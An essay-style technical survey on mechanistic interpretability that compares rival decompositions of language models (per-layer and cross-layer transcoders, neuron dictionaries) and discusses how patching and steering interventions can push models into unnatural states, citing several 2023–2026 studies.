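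Two transcoders, like two sparse autoencoders, can differ by chance alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with about 128,000 features each on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. About 16,500 features had a close match in the other transcoder. Most of those resembled single neurons in the original MLP, so the features that didn't resemble a neuron were the most likely to change between runs.

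One response is that the difference is a real conflict, because the researcher's claim about the network is the substitute model itself. A label such as "size of the input" is too vague to predict how large an effect will be, so the numbers come from the transcoder's weights. A researcher who relies on those weights when they predict correctly must also accept their wrong predictions as part of the claim. On this view, the conflict is real even if the researcher never thought about negative inputs. Similarly, a weather model makes forecasts that nobody at the weather service has considered, and two such models conflict if one forecasts rain and the other doesn't.

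The other response is to limit the claim to the range where the researcher fitted the transcoder. Woodward's account allows this, since a causal claim, like Hooke's law, needs to hold only over some range of interventions. The theories $y = x$ and $y = |x|$ then don't conflict, because they make the same predictions within the fitted range and neither applies outside it.

Almost any intervention takes a network at least slightly outside the range of ordinary data, so limiting predictions strictly to that range would leave hardly any to compare. The range can also be hard to define. In Olah's example, $p$ was among the most common inputs, but lists very close to it, such as $(0.9, 1, 1)$ followed by zeros, may hardly have appeared. Most researchers would still expect an explanation of the network to cover them.

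The choice should depend on how the researcher intends to use the decomposition. A researcher who will use a transcoder to predict the results of edits has to defend those predictions, so the first response applies. A researcher who only wants to describe how features interact on ordinary text can adopt the second response, but has to state before the test what range the decomposition covers and accept that it makes no predictions outside that range.

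### Separating disagreements from artefacts

Retraining can show whether a conflict belongs to the decompositions or to one particular run. Each side trains its substitute several times with different seeds and computes the same prediction from each. Suppose three runs of $D_1$ predict that a logit will fall by 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3, while three runs of $D_2$ predict 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Seeds don't explain this conflict. If the runs of $D_1$ instead predict 0.4, 1.5 and 2.6, and those of $D_2$ predict 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2, then a comparison of one run from each side could show a difference of 2.4 or of almost nothing. In that case the conflict is between runs, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to rival theories of the network. (The numbers and the procedure are a suggestion, not an established method.)

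Retraining with new seeds won't reveal a mistake that occurs in every run. A transcoder trained on Olah's repeated input would probably learn a datapoint feature with most seeds, because the feature is a good way to reduce the training penalty. To detect this mistake, a researcher would also have to change the data, for instance by removing repeated examples, and see whether the predictions change.

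When a prediction fails, the researcher can also look for the layer where it first went wrong. They give the altered activations from the original model to each transcoder separately and compare its output with the real MLP's. If one transcoder's error is much larger than on ordinary text, it is extrapolating badly. If every transcoder is accurate on its own but the final prediction is still wrong, the likely causes are accumulated errors or the frozen attention and normalisation. This check uses the results of the intervention, so it can explain why the prediction failed but doesn't make it any more accurate.

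Errors grow with distance from the intervention, which is a reason to compare predictions a layer or two after it as well as at the output. If two dictionaries agree nearby and differ only many layers later, the difference may reflect their accumulated errors more than the features. Either way, researchers have to test the predicted effect in the original model. This needn't take much extra work, since the open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs and also lets researchers set features to new values and observe how the model's output changes.

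Researchers can also test the training method on a network whose mechanism they already know. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes such a test on an MLP with known features. A transcoder reproduced the MLP's output with a normalised error of only 0.01, but its features' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. Even the transcoder's features therefore differed noticeably from the MLP's own, despite the low reconstruction error. Measuring this difference on a known network gives researchers a more realistic basis for the error bound on a method's predictions than the reconstruction error alone.

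## Interventions that put the original model in unnatural states

Running an intervention in the original model avoids the errors of a learned substitute, which may extrapolate badly. But the intervention can still put the original model in a state that no ordinary input produces. The resulting behavior still reflects the model's weights, but it may reveal little about how the model normally reaches its answers.

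A state can be unnatural in three ways:

- The activation at the site of the intervention is unusual. Multiplying a feature's strength by 15 can do this.
- The activation is mismatched, meaning that it is ordinary in itself but isn't what the earlier layers computed on this input. An example is an activation copied from a prompt about Rome into a prompt about Paris.
- Downstream activity is unusual, meaning that components after the site take values, or combinations of values, that they don't take on ordinary inputs.

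Unusual activations at the intervention site and unusual activity downstream don't always occur together. An unusual activation changes nothing downstream if the later layers don't respond to the direction in which it is unusual. A mismatched activation can look ordinary at the site and still cause later neurons to take values they don't normally take.

### Why mismatches are unavoidable

In an earlier example, $q = 2p$ in both accounts, but they differed on whether $q$ affects the output. A researcher could tell them apart by setting $q$ to 0 while $p$ stayed at 1, but no ordinary input produces that pair of values. If the researcher allowed only pairs that ordinary inputs produce, $q$ would have to stay at 2 while $p$ is 1, so the intervention would change nothing and could not distinguish the accounts.

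A neural network is deterministic, so changing any intermediate value while leaving the earlier values alone creates a combination that the network never computes. This argument follows from the definition of an intervention and isn't taken from a particular source. Woodward's conditions require this mismatch, since an intervention has to free a variable from its usual causes. A researcher can avoid it by replacing everything that the later layers read with values from another prompt, but then the model just completes that prompt. Staying on-distribution therefore can't be an absolute rule, because a researcher who followed it strictly could never separate an intermediate variable from its causes.

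Some mismatches still give the later layers values they could receive on an ordinary input. Suppose $q = p_1 + p_2$, and the later layers read only $p_1$ and $q$. When $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 1, setting $q$ to 3 is a mismatch. But the later layers receive the same pair as on an ordinary input with $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 2$, so they behave as they would on that input. A mismatch is more worrying when it gives later components a combination of values they never normally receive.

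### A proof about patching neurons

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching individual neurons will also produce unusual activations if researchers try enough combinations. In its simplest case, a layer has two neurons and its ordinary activations fill a disc of radius $r$. With the disc's centre as the origin, one input gives the activation $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Patching the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt 2$ from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge of the disc.

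Their general theorem is that patching never leaves the set of ordinary activations if and only if every value of each neuron can occur with every combination of values of the others. A convex set (one with no dents or holes) meets this condition exactly when it is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes, so a ball, an ellipse or a tilted box fails. When the condition fails, some choice of inputs and neurons gives an unusual activation, but a particular patch may still give an ordinary one.

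Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods produced activations in Llama models that were further from the natural distribution than those in a natural comparison set. One method adds the average difference between two groups of activations. Another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction or a larger subspace so that patching it produces the desired answers.

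### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Leaving the natural range is sometimes harmless. If the intervention adds a vector $v$ to the activation vector $h$, and the next weight matrix $W$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then the matrix's output is unchanged because $W(h + v) = Wh$. Similarly, if the later layers respond only to a value's sign, changing it from 5 to 2 has no effect, even if 2 never occurs alongside the layer's other values.

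Grant and colleagues stress that whether an intervention is harmful depends on the claim being made. Adding $v$ can change what individual weights contribute in ways that cancel out in the matrix's output, so it can affect a claim about those contributions but not one about the output.

They call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but influences the output under the intervention. In their example, a small network computes three units from four activations:

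$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network adds the three units and answers A if the total is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two ordinary activations. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| Activation | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $(u_1, u_2, u_3)$ | Total | Total without $u_3$ |
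|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, case 2, after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds in both cases. In case 2 it works through $u_1$, which also produces A on an ordinary input, but in case 1 it works only through $u_3$, which is zero on every ordinary input. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both results as evidence about how the network recognizes A.

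Grant and colleagues then move the altered case 1 activation to the nearest mixture of ordinary A activations, and the network outputs B again. They take this to confirm that the effect came from leaving the natural range. But the nearest mixture is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two A activations, and its total is 0. The network doesn't classify this average as A, so a point between ordinary activations isn't necessarily ordinary.

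The damage can also stay hidden. In an extended version of the example, the altered activation makes the model answer A in some contexts and a third answer, C, in others where C wouldn't normally appear. A researcher who tested only the first set of contexts would see nothing wrong.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

An earlier version of this worry led to a dispute about what patching shows. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a network that turns an input $x$ into the activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. They call $h_1$ disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only $h_3$ seems to carry the input to the output.

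Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output is 5. Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The second patch adds half of the difference between the runs in the disconnected entry, $h_1$, to the dormant entry, $h_2$. The direction therefore appears to carry the input, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion.

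They also found this illusion in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Patching the whole activation of one MLP layer increased the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching along a single trained direction in the same activation reduced it by 46.7%. When they kept only the part of the direction that the layer's output weights respond to, the reduction was 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same step changed the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Such illusions can easily arise in the MLP layer because it has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from the output.

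Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" and view these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also argue that even $h_3$, the direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, fails the test with output weights. Only a fifth of $h_3$'s squared length lies along the direction that the output weights respond to, and patching with that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

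This result depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than a unit vector. Rescaling it to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues did, removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. With rescaling, the patched activation is $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so $h_3$ passes. The suspect direction also passes with rescaling. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the 1.8 for $h_3$. These checks are new here. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't single out the suspect direction in this network.

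Makelov and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the axes makes the suspect direction take the role of $h_3$. The same freedom to rotate the axes made the neuron and rotated descriptions compatible in an earlier example. They argue that GPT-2 is different because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

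Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. Their argument is reasonable, because circuits often spread a signal over several components. Neither group could determine how often a successful patch works through a dormant pathway, because nobody knew which of GPT-2's pathways were genuine.

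### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by building hidden pathways into real models. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, using GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main tasks were subject–verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are") and gender ("The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he").

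Each configuration with planted pathways has 24 extra units. A unit turns on only if the input to a later layer goes further in some direction than it does on any benchmark prompt, so the units stay off on those prompts and don't change the model's behaviour. After an intervention, Liu and Chen can switch the units off and see whether the answer flips back. If it does, the intervention produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

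Liu and Chen first tested whether the activation at the site distinguishes wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine success, so 0.5 is chance. On the gender task, two measures of distance from ordinary activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, meaning that wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Neither distance scored above 0.62 on any task, which is evidence against the common practice of checking only whether the edited activation looks normal.

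Their alternative tests downstream activity. For each MLP neuron after the site, they record its range in ordinary runs that end in the same answer, excluding the top and bottom 0.1% of values. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range. The score is the margin lost through clamping, divided by the model's typical margin. For example, if an intervention gives the new answer a margin of 3 logits, clamping changes this to −1, and the typical margin is 2, the score is $(3 + 1)/2 = 2$. A change that doesn't affect activity in the later layers scores 0.

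How well the test works depends on how the pathway is built. When the pathway added new units or pushed existing neurons outside their normal ranges, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. Liu and Chen treat this part as a sanity check, because clamping a unit that is normally always zero switches it off.

The harder design spreads the signal over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its usual range, so only the combination is unnatural. Clamping then has little to correct, and the scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Liu and Chen tried first moving the downstream activations towards typical combinations. This raised the scores to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but the gender-task scores were only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen. They consider the problem unsolved.

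DAS was good at finding the planted pathways. When it was trained on models whose pathways pushed neurons outside their ranges, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task got most of their margin from those pathways. On GPT-2, adding a training penalty for unusual downstream activity reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS was also barred from the directions that normally carry the information, most of its remaining successes on the gender task still came from planted pathways.

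### How often it happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways can't show how often real models behave this way, so Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the unmodified models. They counted successes with a score above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical margin. For ordinary patches, average differences and DAS, these were at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

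They then made DAS avoid the main directions in which activations vary, along with the direction DAS had originally found. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times when they excluded just one main direction, and none of these successes scored above 1. This suggests the model spreads the genuine signal over many directions.

Qwen was the exception. With one main direction excluded, 49 of 154 successful interventions on verb agreement scored above 1, as did 10 of 71 on gender. All of these were interventions at the final token, where patching the whole activation produced no scores above 1. They had pushed normally active neurons outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't switch off a natural pathway to check, and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

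The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only one kind of hidden pathway, the kind that pushes individual neurons outside their ranges. In models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their values was unusual. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

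### Steering along a curve

Another approach is to choose more natural interventions. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages formed a loop with the days in order. Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the loop. If the loop were a circle, for example, the straight line from $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$ would pass through $(0, 0)$, where there are no ordinary activations.

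Manifold steering instead fits a smooth curve through the averages and moves along it. Moving from Monday to Thursday this way shifted the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Straight-line steering made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. Across tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural output distributions than outputs from straight-line steering.

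Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found followed the curve better than a straight line did, with a fit of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays, where 1 is perfect. This is evidence that the curve matters to how the model works and isn't just a convenient way to draw the data.

To compare two decompositions, a researcher could use points on such a curve as the replacement activations and translate them into each decomposition's terms in the usual way. This reduces the problem of unusual activations but leaves the mismatch, because the prompt is still about one day while the activation represents another. The planted pathways also show that natural outputs don't prove the neurons in between behaved naturally. The method also requires knowing how the values of a concept relate to each other, which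 is easy for weekdays and hard for something like sycophancy. So far, Wurgaft and colleagues have used it only to change a model's final answers, whereas decompositions mostly differ in how they describe the intermediate steps.

### Which interventions should count

Suppose one decomposition of the network in the table includes all three units, and another leaves out $u_3$ because it is always zero. (Neither this comparison nor the two readings below comes from the literature.) The two decompositions agree on every ordinary activation and on altered case 2. On altered case 1, the first predicts a total of 0.5 and the second predicts 0. Whether this is a conflict depends on which interventions belong in the family.

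On the wide reading, all interventions count. The two accounts then conflict at any tolerance below 0.5, and running the network shows that the shorter one is wrong. On the narrow reading, only interventions that keep downstream activity natural count. The altered case 1 is excluded because it activates $u_3$, so the accounts don't conflict. Any conflict on the narrow reading is also a conflict on the wide reading.

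The wide reading suits anyone who plans to edit or steer the model, because a dormant pathway affects the result even if it is never otherwise active. Liu and Chen accept that unusual downstream activity may not matter for the claim that a direction is enough to control behaviour. Wu and colleagues would go further and treat a dormant pathway as interesting causal structure in its own right.

A drawback of counting conflicts in unnatural states is that almost any two learned dictionaries will conflict if someone steers the model hard enough, often only because they extrapolate differently. Searching for the interventions on which they differ most could make this worse, since distributed alignment search (DAS) readily found hidden pathways while optimizing for a different goal.

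The narrow reading avoids these irrelevant conflicts but has several drawbacks. The natural range depends on the inputs used to measure it. Liu and Chen's pathways are inactive on the benchmark prompts, but other text might activate them. If a model has a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers, two decompositions with conflicting predictions about the backdoor will seem compatible unless the inputs include the phrase.

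The narrow reading can also exclude interventions that researchers care about. Ablating GPT-2's name mover heads makes the backup heads do more than usual. If this takes the backup heads outside their natural range, the narrow reading excludes the experiment that reveals them.

Where "downstream" begins also matters. In the network of Makelov and colleagues, only the output comes after the patched activation, and 5 is an ordinary output, so the narrow reading allows the suspect patch. An account that drops $h_2$ because it is always zero is wrong on either reading.

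Finally, a researcher can no longer find a conflict just by comparing predictions, because they first have to run the original model to see which interventions keep its activity natural. The best available test for this often misses unusual combinations. As with translation rules, the researcher should fix the ranges before seeing the results.

Two decompositions that differ only in how they describe dormant pathways give conflicting descriptions of the network, but not of the mechanism behind its ordinary answers. In the example, $u_3$ contributes nothing to those answers. It is therefore better to use the narrow reading for questions about how a model normally works and the wide reading for questions about what will happen if somebody changes it.

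A head-to-head test can serve both purposes if it uses the wide family and records which interventions the clamping test flags. Suppose two dictionaries make conflicting predictions for 12 of 100 interventions. If the clamping test flags 11 of the 12, the dictionaries differ mainly over states the model probably doesn't reach by itself. If it flags only one, they more likely disagree about the model's ordinary mechanism, though some of the other 11 interventions could still depend on unusual combinations that the test can't detect.

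## Two comparisons of rival decompositions

Two studies from 2026 compare rival decompositions of the same networks. One compares cross-layer transcoders with transcoders that have a separate dictionary for each layer, and the other compares transcoders with the network's own neurons. Neither study stated both sides' predictions before running interventions, so it takes some work to see which disagreements are conflicts under the criterion.

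### A two-step circuit and a lookup table

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* starts from a toy network that Lange and colleagues built by hand, so they knew its mechanism. It has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1, and computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$. The answer is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

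$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron, which is 1 only if both XORs are true:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

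Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the inputs are still there when the second layer runs.

Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer version learned second-layer features that take $e$ to $h$ as input, as the real neuron does. The cross-layer version used none of its second-layer features and only eight of its 32 first-layer features, which together worked as a lookup table. Four of these each detect one of the four input combinations with a true answer, and write both the intermediate values and the final output. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values.

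The network computes $e$ through $h$ from the inputs, then computes $i$ from those values. In the cross-layer account, the inputs produce $e$ through $h$ and also produce $i$ directly. Accounts A and B in the earlier example with $p$ and $q$ had the same kind of difference, and both fitted the same observations.

Training encourages such shortcuts because an active cross-layer feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. TopK training limits only the number of active features, so additional output vectors don't count toward the limit. JumpReLU training penalizes the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's output vectors. Concatenating $N$ vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length $\sqrt N$, so a feature that writes to 16 layers incurs a penalty of 4, while 16 separate features incur a total of 16. Neither rule rewards a transcoder for keeping the network's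 intermediate steps.

In the toy network, though, the saving is less clear than this argument suggests. On each of the four true inputs, the network has three active neurons and the lookup table has one active feature. But the network has only one active neuron on the eight inputs where exactly one XOR is true, and none on the remaining four, so its average is 1.25. The learned table has two or three active features on each of those 12 inputs, which makes its average at least 1.75. A complete table, with a separate feature for every input, would need only one. Sparsity therefore favours some lookup table over the network's own method, but apparently not the one that training found. (These counts are new here. Lange and colleagues also standardised the activations, which turns a zero into a non-zero target and may have changed the costs.)

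Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing the output vectors separately, so that writing to 16 layers would incur a penalty of 16. They hadn't tried this, but a reader of an earlier version had tested it informally on Qwen 3 models and reported little change in how the active features were spread across layers. Although the experiment was informal, it is a reason to doubt that the joined length is the main cause.

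### Setting one intermediate value to zero

For the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$, $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i = 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 - 1 = 1$. If a researcher sets $e$ to 0 after the first layer has run, the second layer computes $\text{ReLU}(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 - 1) = 0$.

The cross-layer account gets $i$ from features that read only $a$ to $d$, and these haven't changed. Its prediction stays at 1, unless one of the second-layer features that never turned on before happens to turn on now. An account based on the network's neurons predicts 0, so the two conflict at any tolerance below 1, and the cross-layer account is wrong. (Lange and colleagues point out that breaking the link between the layers breaks the network. The numerical comparison is new here.)

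After the edit, $a$ and $b$ differ while $e$ and $f$ are both 0, which never happens on an ordinary input. But the second-layer neuron's only inputs are $e$ to $h$, and these equal $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ whenever $a = b$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$. So the neuron responds as it does in ordinary runs, and the conflict exists on both the wide and the narrow reading of which interventions count.

The per-layer transcoder was not trained on this combination either, and it predicts 0 only because of the weights it learned. Its second-layer encoder has non-zero weights only for $e$ to $h$, so it receives the same values as on the ordinary input above, where it correctly gives 0. The training data did not force this result. The inputs are still in the residual stream, so the second layer of a per-layer transcoder could also have learned four features that each recognize one true input from $a$ to $d$. That version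 would fit all 16 inputs with at most one active second-layer feature at a time, and it would wrongly predict 1 for this combination.

The table gives the results of several edits on the same input. The per-layer column uses a simplified version of the transcoder, with one feature that outputs half of $e + f + g + h$ when that sum is above 1.5 and zero otherwise.

| Edit after the first layer | $(e, f, g, h)$ | Network | Per-layer account | Cross-layer account |
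|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $e$ to 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set all four to 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set $e$ to 0 and $f$ to 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $e$ to 3 | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, $e$ takes a value it never has on ordinary inputs, and both accounts' predictions are wrong. The per-layer account has roughly the right mechanism but extrapolates badly. A researcher who tested only this row would find that the predictions conflict but learn little from it.

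The cross-layer transcoder gives a definite output for edits between the layers, because its second-layer encoders read the residual stream after the edit. It is therefore hard to defend it as a description only of how outputs depend on inputs. Another reader of the earlier version asked whether the difference matters, given that a single layer could compute the whole function. Lange answered that the real circuit has two separate steps and that the transcoder is meant to teach us how the model solved the task. Anyone who edits the network has a more practical reason to care, since the lookup table predicts the wrong result for removing $e$.

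The same test can separate two situations that look alike in a cross-layer transcoder. In the first, several layers build up one feature together, each adding to the same direction, so a single cross-layer feature summarises them well. In the second, one layer computes an intermediate result that a later layer transforms into something else. Breaking the link between the layers should leave the behaviour largely intact in the first case and destroy it in the second.

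### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same shortcut. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, which they also trained jointly across layers, the number of active features was similar in every layer.

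The peak at the first layer doesn't seem to be general. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They allowed 360 active features per token, and training determined how these were divided among the layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 each, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, while the last layer received 0.9. A JumpReLU version peaked in the same layer. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct, which explains much of this pattern. Some early layers did get more than their reconstruction error would suggest (13.8 in layer 3, for instance), and Zhuo and colleagues connect this with Lange and colleagues' point that output vectors incur little penalty. This gives some support for a bias towards early layers, but the bias is much weaker in this model than in GPT-2.

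For Gemma 2 2B, Lange and colleagues used existing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs for several dozen prompts, including memorized text, news and sentences they wrote. They added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly linearly. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

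This is weaker evidence than it looks. A feature that reads at the first layer and writes at the twentieth counts as a first-layer feature, so the total would shift towards early layers even if every cross-layer feature were faithful. The two transcoders also came from different projects, so they differ in more than architecture. Like the GPT-2 counts, these results measure the substitutes. They suggest where to look for a conflict, but no intervention on the original model tested them.

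### The MIT licence

Lange and colleagues also examined one prompt in detail, asking how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The phrase comes from the MIT licence, a standard software licence that the model has memorized.

The per-layer graph has two important groups of features near the end. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes present-tense verbs in general. Together they push the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. On this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar and adds a small memorized correction.

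The cross-layer graph also has a feature that promotes "sell" and one that responds to the commas in this particular list. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which identify individual words or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features. On this account, the model looks up the next word from the text of the licence and makes little use of grammar.

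To test the verb features, they had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the first group and none of the second. They then steered two of the features with a multiplier of −0.7, which changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence with a similar list, the same steering changed the predictions from the present tense to participles such as "publishing".

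These results show that the features respond to something more general than the MIT licence and that their directions can change the model's output. They don't show that the memorized prediction normally depends on these features. The two features are in layers 22 and 25, the latter being the model's last layer, and they write vectors that make present-tense verbs more likely, more or less directly. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream carries through to the output, so subtracting such a vector should make those verbs less likely even if the cross-layer account is right. A negative multiplier also does more than remove the feature's contribution, so the result is a poor guide to how much the feature contributes on this prompt.

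Lange and colleagues didn't compute what the cross-layer transcoder predicts for the same edit, so the two accounts may not conflict. An edit like setting $e$ to 0 would be more informative. A researcher could run the model on "publishing, distributing, sublicensing, and/or", record the activation at "or" just before layer 22, and patch it into the licence run only along the direction that the layer 22 verb feature reads, leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

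The patch has some direct effect on the output, which can be calculated under either account. Beyond this effect, the per-layer account predicts that the verb feature weakens and the preference for "sell" over "selling" falls. The cross-layer account predicts no further change if none of its later features respond to the patch. If the model's preference barely changed, the per-layer graph would be the misleading one. Lange and colleagues accept that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder, and they call the evidence from language models preliminary.

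As another check, Lange and colleagues propose training a cross-layer transcoder in which each feature can write only to the next few layers, for example five, but they haven't trained one. If the verb features appeared in it, the original disagreement would probably be a side effect of long-range writing.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

The second comparison began when Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from transcoder features and from neurons, and noticed that many features had a neuron that behaved almost identically. If two decompositions contain the same units under different names, some of their apparent disagreement is only about naming.

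They first had to turn neurons into a sparse dictionary. In the models they studied, each neuron takes two readings of the layer's input, $g$ and $u$, and has the activation

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth version of ReLU, so $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large. The activation can be positive or negative, and the neuron often responds to different things in the two cases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two units. When $g$ and $u$ are both large and about equal, $a$ is roughly $g$ times $u$, and it rises fastest along the sum of the two directions that the neuron reads. For strong negative activations, the relevant direction is their difference. Each unit therefore has approximately one input direction and one output direction, just like a transcoder feature. To make the list sparse, they keep the strongest activations on each token, typically 32 to 128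 of them, and set the rest to zero.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose input and output directions both have a high cosine similarity to those of the same neuron. The threshold is usually 0.6 or 0.7. In most transcoders, these features form a visibly separate cluster.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neuron features in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These features make up a small part of most dictionaries but are active far more often than other features. In the Gemma 3 models, two thirds of the way through the network, they accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest, at a threshold of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each network, their share ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and exceeded half in seven of them. Neuron features therefore make up about half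 of what is active in late layers, though the share depends on the threshold and the transcoder.

Neuron features are also common in circuits. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the features in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested, and they remained about as common when only the most influential features were kept. In the first third, where the two decompositions overlap much less, their share was at most 33%.

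### Two names for one unit

The disagreement disappears when the two units match closely. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder account might attribute an effect to feature 10,995 while a neuron account attributes it to neuron 1,938. The neuron's activation predicts almost perfectly whether the feature is active, and both write in nearly the same direction. Ablating either should give nearly the same prediction, so the two accounts describe one unit.

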